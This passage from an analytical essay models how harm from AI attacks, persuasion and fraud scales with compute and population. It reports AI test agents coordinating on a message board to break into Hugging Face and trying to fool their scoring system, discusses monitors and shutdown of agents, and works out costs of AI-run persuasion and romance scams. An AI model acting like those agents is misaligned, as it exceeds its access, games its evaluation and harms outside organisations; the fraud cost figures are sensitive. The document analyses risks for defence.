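The attack spread among the agents somewhat like a contagion, because each message could draw in more agents. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the main board, and after six hours 76 had. When the break-in began to work, more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined it.

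However, messages could recruit only agents that OpenAI had already started. Many more joined when the company launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. If it launched 20,000 agents in all, 6% of them found the board and 3.5% attacked Hugging Face. If it launched more, those shares were lower.

The number of potential victims did not affect the size of the test. If twice as many companies like Hugging Face had existed, OpenAI would have run the same test with the same number of agents.

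But more users could have made the break-in easier. One agent found 14 exposed logins, and a company with more users probably has more such leaks. If each user had a one-in-a-million chance of leaking a usable login, the chance of at least one leak would be 63% with a million users, 86% with two million and more than 99.9% with ten million. Extra users therefore help an attacker only while leaks are rare.

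### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running simultaneously, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process killed them, since the agents had not discussed running out of budget together, but it does not know why they stopped. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

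OpenAI discovered the agents only on 19 July, through an alert about its own systems, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On 27 June, for example, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised the responders that they did not need to stop the run.

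### A formula for capacity

To estimate what a given amount of compute could do, let M be the compute available to an attacker and m the compute that one running agent uses. The attacker can then run M / m agents at once. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many human-level AI systems could exist at the same time, uses the same division. If each agent attempts v tasks per hour and a share p of the attempts succeed, the number of successful tasks per hour is

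C = (M / m) × v × p

In an attack that lasts T hours, the number of successful tasks is C × T. If each one does an amount of harm k, then

toll = min(k × C × T, f × N)

where f × N is, as before, the most harm the population at risk could suffer.

For M / m, we can use a figure from Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. (Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives "over 30,000".) Those agents do research and engineering, so we use the figure only to show how many agents one developer can run.

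The July intrusion gives a very rough value for v × p. Most agents stopped about 21 hours after the first successful reading of Hugging Face's files. If all 700 had worked throughout, they would have spent about 15,000 agent-hours on one breach. At that rate, 30,000 agents could carry out two such breaches per hour, 48 per day or 1,440 in 30 days. The table shows the toll for different numbers of organisations that the agents could reach and break into.

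| Organisations at risk | Breached by 30,000 agents | Breached by 60,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,440 | 2,000 |
| 4,000 | 1,440 | 2,880 |
| 8,000 | 1,440 | 2,880 |

The pattern is the same as in the drone example. In the last two rows, alpha is 0 and the toll doubles when the compute doubles, while in the first row the attacker runs out of organisations to attack.

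One breach is a weak basis for a rate. The 15,000-hour figure could be far too high, because many agents joined late and a single agent found working logins and the first way to read the company's files. It could also be too low, because it leaves out the days of preparation and the agents that carried on until 13 July, and because other organisations may be harder to break into than Hugging Face.

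The cost would not stop a wealthy attacker. gentic.news reports that Anthropic's agents used about 800 compute-hours and $18,000 on a research project, or roughly $22 per hour. If hacking costs the same per hour, 15,000 hours would come to about $340,000.

### How many agents a developer could run

Anthropic's 30,000 agents were on a single platform and used only part of the company's compute. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how many people's work all of OpenAI's compute could do if the company used it to run AI models on tasks those models could already handle.

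According to a besthub.dev summary of one of their methods, GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 million to 8 million for an eight-hour workday. On that basis, OpenAI could deploy 2.4 million to 24 million digital workers, which implies a supply of about 19 trillion tokens per day.

We can use that supply in the formula without knowing how many agents run at once, because M / m × v, the number of attempts per hour, equals the tokens available per hour divided by the tokens one attempt uses. If an attempt on an organisation took 100 million tokens, 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough for 190,000 attempts. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, there would be 1,900 breaches a day.

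No developer would give up all its customers to do this, and the estimate is very uncertain. Its median is 7.43 million digital workers, but its 90% interval runs from 0.4 million to about 300 million. The top of that range is 750 times the bottom, so any toll we calculate from it is uncertain by the same factor.

### Whether more compute brings more harm

Under the formula, harm is proportional to compute only if v and p stay the same as M grows. Attackers can use extra compute to attack more targets, let each agent work for longer, or put more agents on the same target.

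OpenAI gave its agents different reasoning budgets and found that those that could reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. It also found that the chance of taking part in the Hugging Face attack could rise with the number of reasoning tokens. These findings are about how often agents misbehaved, not how much damage each one did. Task difficulty may also explain part of the increase, since an agent with an impossible task has reason both to keep going and to cheat.

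The UK AI Security Institute tested hacking ability more directly in early 2026 by giving models different token budgets for an attack on a simulated company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. If performance follows a power law, this gain implies an exponent of about 0.2, meaning performance grows much more slowly than compute. An attacker with ten times the compute could get up to 1.6 times as far into one network or make ten times as many attempts of the original length.

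Spreading the compute more widely looks better on those numbers, but whether it is better depends on the target. The simulated attack had 32 steps. If only the last step does damage, ten attempts that each stop halfway do none, while a single longer attempt might succeed. More compute could then raise the toll more than proportionally, because it takes agents past the point where they had been failing.

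Putting more agents on one target also has mixed results. METR found that the agents on the board reached milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own test runs so that others could learn from them. But the agents also duplicated work and got into conflicts, and by 13 July they had still not found a general way to fool the scoring system. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

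### When people still do part of the work

Extra compute does little if an attack has to wait for people. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

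Suppose an intrusion used to take a hacker 100 hours. If AI does 80% of the work, the hacker spends 20 hours on each target and can handle five times as many. If AI does 90%, the hacker can handle ten times as many. Once the hackers have no hours left, more compute doesn't help unless the attackers recruit more people.

The number of targets in that campaign may have depended little on either kind of capacity. Spies choose organisations that hold something they want, and these spies may have had only 30 on their list.

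AI agents carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face without human direction. Some agents found the target and assigned tasks to hundreds of others. The only remaining limits on the attack were the number of agents available and whatever stopped them.

### Compute growth and population growth

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow by a factor of 2.25 per year until the end of 2027, from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips to 100 million. World population grows by about 0.85% per year. At those rates, compute doubles in about ten months and population in about 82 years.

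Suppose an attack today would breach 100 organisations, and compute limits the number. The table compares two forecasts for a similar attack by someone with the same share of the world's compute.

| Years from now | Forecast tied to population | Forecast tied to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 225 |
| 2 | 102 | 506 |
| 3 | 103 | 1,139 |

The population-based forecast is too low by more than half after one year and by a factor of 11 after three. Rescaling by population can greatly overstate the toll an old air raid would have today, but here it would understate the toll of repeating an attack only a few years old.

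AI 2027's growth rate is a forecast that covers only three years. The number of agents could also grow faster or slower than compute. More efficient software lowers m, so the same chips run more agents, while larger models and longer reasoning raise m. Better models also raise p. In Palisade Research's self-copying tests, the success rate grew by a larger factor in nine months than compute does in a year.

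Attackers would also have to compete with everyone else for compute. In May 2026 a newsletter in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. If that continues, compute will stay scarce and could become more expensive. An attacker who rents it might get a shrinking share of the world's compute, even as the total grows.

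### Targets and physical access

An attacker with enough compute may run out of worthwhile targets before it runs out of compute. The July agents broke into Hugging Face because they thought it might hold clues about their test. Activity fell partly because most agents had stopped running, but METR also points to the lack of useful results. Several hundred more agents would have had little reason to attack anything else. A criminal gang has more targets to choose from, but it would probably start with the organisations that can pay the most, so each extra agent would bring in less money. Similarly, once a nuclear attacker has hit the largest cities, each extra warhead would kill fewer people.

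Killing people through a computer network requires access to something physical, such as hospital equipment or a water supply. Suppose a country has 200 water plants, and attackers can reach and control ten of them through the internet. If 30,000 agents together made 48 breaches per day, they would take over all ten in about five hours. Doubling the compute would save the attackers only two and a half hours.

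In this case the harm would again depend on population. If each of the ten plants served twice as many people, the same ten breaches would endanger twice as many. Alpha would be 0 for the number of breached organisations and 1 for the number of people harmed, because k, the harm per breach, grows with the number of people who rely on each system. Similarly, a data breach at a company with 100 million users exposes more people than one at a company with a million, and may take no more compute.

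### Detection and the power to switch agents off

The toll also depends on T, the time before someone stops the attack. If T is the same for large and small attacks, doubling the number of agents doubles the toll. But large attacks are easier to notice. In early July, OpenAI's agents sent so much traffic through the shared software system that it stopped working, which set off an alert and an investigation. If doubling the agents from 30,000 to 60,000 cuts the time before anyone notices from 30 days to 15, the attack still breaches 1,440 organisations, so the extra compute doesn't raise the toll.

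Defenders can use compute too. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action by agents on Anthropic's platform before it takes effect. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts per week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. If the number of agents doubled but the number of reviewers did not, people would see a smaller share of the suspicious cases. METR estimates that its investigation afterwards used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days, slightly more than the breach itself would have cost at $22 per agent-hour.

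A developer that does notice has a strong advantage because it can stop all its agents together. Whatever happened on 12 July stopped hundreds of agents at once, and could presumably have stopped thousands just as quickly. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI ended the ExploitGym runs and disabled the test. By 23 July it had shut down all work on the family of models that drove the attack, except for one version that it found and stopped on 29 July.

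This works only on compute that the developer controls. It would not work against someone running an open-weight model on rented chips, or against an AI worm running on hijacked machines. It also came too late for Hugging Face. OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time after 8 July, but the attack ended six days before the company learned of it.

When agents attack without instructions, the share of them that misbehaves also matters. When OpenAI retested its models on ExploitGym with the instructions and software its customers use, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by up to a factor of 100. If the number of attackers had fallen by the same factor, there would have been seven instead of 700, and perhaps fewer, since most joined after reading messages from others. Such safeguards give little protection against a deliberate attack, because the attacker would leave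 them out.

### The number of people as a ceiling

An attack cannot kill more people than it can reach, however much compute the attacker has. Suppose an attack could kill 1,000 people today and its toll grew 2.25 times per year along with compute. After about 20 years, the calculated toll would exceed the world's population. The actual toll would have reached f × N long before then, and more compute would not raise it further.

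## AI persuasion and fraud, one conversation per person

An AI model that persuades people one at a time needs some compute for every conversation, so either compute or population could limit the toll. The toll here is the number of people persuaded or, for fraud, the number who lose money. Compute is now so cheap that a well-funded campaign would probably run out of people willing to talk before it ran out of compute.

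### AI models against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then talked with an AI model or a person who argued for the proposal, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking with an AI or a person. A control group talked with an AI model about a non-political topic.

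The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control chat did. Every group of people did worse.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points gained over control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
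| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and earned bonuses for doing well. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, but it brought no statistically clear improvement.

The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters.

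In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked to an AI model gave 21 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, when the researchers offered a new bonus, the effect on donations had also disappeared.

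*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study published in *Science*, examined what makes AI models persuasive. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. After a month, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

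The study's fitted trend implies that training a model with ten times as much compute would add only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Choosing each reply with a second model, trained to predict which replies persuade, raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9. That made the small model at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o, so a persuasion campaign wouldn't need the most expensive models.

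### The cost of talking to a whole country

Suppose a country of 50 million people has 40 million adults, and someone wants an AI model to have one conversation with each of them. In the 2026 experiments, a typical conversation had six AI replies of about 294 words each. That is about 1,760 words in total, or 2,350 tokens at four tokens for every three words.

The model also has to read its instructions and the conversation so far before each reply. If the instructions take up 1,000 tokens and the person writes 25 words at a time, the model reads about 12,600 tokens over the six turns.

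Prices differ widely between models, so suppose a provider charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Each conversation would then cost about 12 cents, with 6.3 cents for reading and 5.9 cents for writing. Talking to all 40 million adults would cost about $4.9 million.

The costs of a real campaign provide a rough check. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, paid about 5 cents per conversation to run their chatbot, but the chatbot typically wrote only 260 to 280 words in each one. At the same cost per word, the longer conversations would cost about 33 cents each, or $13 million for the country.

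A large AI developer would have more than enough compute. The 40 million conversations would use about 0.6 trillion tokens. At the 19 trillion tokens per day estimated for OpenAI in the previous section, that would take 45 minutes. If that estimate were ten times too high, the job would still take less than eight hours.

Human persuaders would need 9.3 million hours to hold the same conversations at 14 minutes each. At the £140 per hour the canvassers earned, that would cost £1.3 billion. The supply of persuaders used to limit how many of these conversations could take place, and AI therefore removes most of that limit.

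### The cost of finding people who will talk

The 12-cent figure applies only when someone is willing to talk. Chen and colleagues tested this by advertising a political chatbot on Meta's platforms. They spent about $200 on adverts and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model.

In their survey experiments, a chatbot conversation raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points, measured five weeks later. If the people who answered the advert were equally persuadable, one in 20 conversations would win a supporter, at a cost of $74. Recruiting people through a paid survey site would lower this to $48. Compute accounts for only about $1 of either figure.

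Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter with ordinary video adverts costs $100, but their comparison with the chatbot is sensitive to their assumptions. They assumed that adverts have 1% of their experimental effect in the real world, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate, 14%, would lower the cost to about $7. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect in the same way.

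Their second advert offered people $1 to chat. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Each of those conversations cost about $3.70. The table applies these figures to countries of different sizes, assuming every adult sees the advert.

| Adults | Most who would take part | Conversations for $500,000 | Conversations for $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 88,000 | 88,000 | 88,000 |
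| 40 million | 354,000 | 135,000 | 354,000 |
| 80 million | 708,000 | 135,000 | 708,000 |

A $500,000 campaign runs out of money in the two larger countries, so doubling the population from 40 million to 80 million adds no conversations and alpha is 0. A $5 million campaign runs out of willing people in all three countries, so alpha is 1. Free compute would raise the smaller campaign's total only from 135,000 conversations to about 138,000.

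In the 40-million country, the larger campaign would win about 18,000 supporters if one conversation in 20 succeeded. This is the ceiling f × N from the first section's formula, with f at about 0.04%. The campaign could still raise f by spending more compute on each conversation to make it more persuasive, which would make sense because compute is cheap and willing listeners are scarce.

Someone who controls a popular chatbot would not have to advertise to reach people, because hundreds of millions already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI developers could influence public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The number of users would then limit how many people a developer could influence, but those users could be a large share of the population.

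### Scarce attention and rival messages

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. In the 2026 study they earned about £12 per hour, or £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation. Paying 40 million adults at that rate would cost £112 million, more than 20 times the estimated compute cost.

Other researchers also doubt that persuasive models will easily find an audience. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still consume little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers studying persuasion have paid too little attention to how many people see a message.

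The evidence that AI can change what people do also comes from paid participants. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a conversation with an AI model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The population at risk from a campaign to prompt action may therefore be smaller and consist mainly of sympathisers.

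Rival campaigns could also cancel each other out. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), AI voice conversations that took opposite stances moved opinions 0.96 points one way and 0.38 the other. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (2026) reports a similar result for short videos about a proposed security law in China. Videos supporting the law made people 4.8 percentage points less willing to send the government critical feedback, and videos opposing it made them 6.6 points more willing.

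If the effects of the Chinese videos added up, someone who watched both kinds would become 1.8 points more willing to criticise. But these figures measure each side separately, and people who hear both might respond differently. The effects also cancel only when both sides reach the same people, so cancellation would give little protection if one side had a much larger audience.

### Whether persuaded people persuade others

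A persuasion campaign would be self-propagating if the people it convinced then convinced others. Its reproduction number, R, is the number of other people each convert persuades, on average. If R is below 1, the final number of converts is 1/(1 − R) times the number the AI persuades directly. At an R of 0.2, 18,000 direct converts would become 22,500, and the toll would still scale with the number of AI conversations.

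None of the experiments above measured R. The closest evidence is about people's willingness to share information. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) tested messages encouraging environmentally friendly behaviour and found that messages using three psychological strategies did not make people more willing to share information than a message with no set strategy. AI models simulating people overestimated how much real people would share, so such simulations could make persuasion look more contagious than it is.

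R seems unlikely to exceed 1 for an ordinary policy argument. If each convert persuaded one listener in 20, as the chatbot did in the calculation above, each would have to argue the case with more than 20 people for R to pass 1. Most converts would probably persuade a smaller share, since untrained people had little more than a third of the AI models' effect in the 2026 experiments. R is probably above zero, though, because political messages can influence the friends of the people who receive them. A rumour or a call to protest might spread much more easily than an argument about tax or housing.

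### AI-assisted fraud

Fraudsters also have to find people who will talk to them, but each success can bring in far more money. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds a friendship or romance by text message over weeks or months, then steers the victim towards a fake investment. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% found targets and built trust with them. Senior staff then took over to extract the money.

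The researchers also ran a week-long experiment in which 22 people each exchanged messages with a human operator and an AI agent, believing both were human. People complied with 46% of the AI agent's requests, compared with 18% of the human operators' requests. The sample was very small, and complying with a request in an experiment is much easier than handing over savings. But the result suggests that AI could build trust at least as well as the workers do now.

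Suppose AI took over the work of that 87%, and the syndicate moved all 300 staff to the remaining jobs. If the work in those jobs grows in proportion to the number of victims, the syndicate could handle nearly eight times as many. Unless AI also took over the final stage, human labour would still limit the toll, as in the AI-assisted espionage campaign in the previous section.

Compute is a larger expense in a long scam than in a single political conversation. Suppose a scam takes 3,000 replies, and for each one the model reads 5,000 tokens and writes 50. At the prices assumed earlier, that costs about $79 per target. If only one target in 100 paid, the compute would cost $7,900 per paying victim. A scammer who took tens of thousands of dollars from each of those victims would still profit, but the expense gives scammers a reason to drop unpromising targets early, as they already do to save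 labour.

The number of people contacted can therefore be much larger than the number who lose money. Suppose scammers message 10 million people, 1% reply and 2% of those who reply lose money. That makes 100,000 conversations and 2,000 victims. Messaging 20 million people would double the number of victims, and so would persuading 4% of those who reply instead of 2%. Once the scammers have messaged everyone they can reach, extra messages mostly go to people who have already ignored them. The number of victims then depends on the size of the population and the share of people who fall for the scam.

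Official figures count only people who report a crime. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of nearly $21 billion. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, just over 22,000 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses. The average loss was about $40,000 for complaints that mentioned AI and $21,000 for all complaints.

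This does not show that AI doubled the loss per victim, because investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI-related losses and tends to cost victims more than other crimes whether or not the scammer uses AI. The FBI also says its AI figures may be too low, and many victims of a text-message scam could not know that a model wrote the messages.

Total complaints rose by 17% in a year, far faster than the American population. Better reporting could explain some of the rise, but it also suggests that scammers had not yet reached everyone they could deceive. As long as that is true, cheaper AI labour could raise the number of victims even if the population doesn't grow.

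Scammers also need accounts to contact people. Gressel and colleagues report that scammers often paid $70 to $100 for the identity documents to set up a fake profile, enough to pay for several hundred of the 12-cent conversations above. If platforms blocked fake profiles faster, scammers would need more of them to reach the same number of people. Filters that look for suspicious messages may help less, since the three that the researchers tested flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations.
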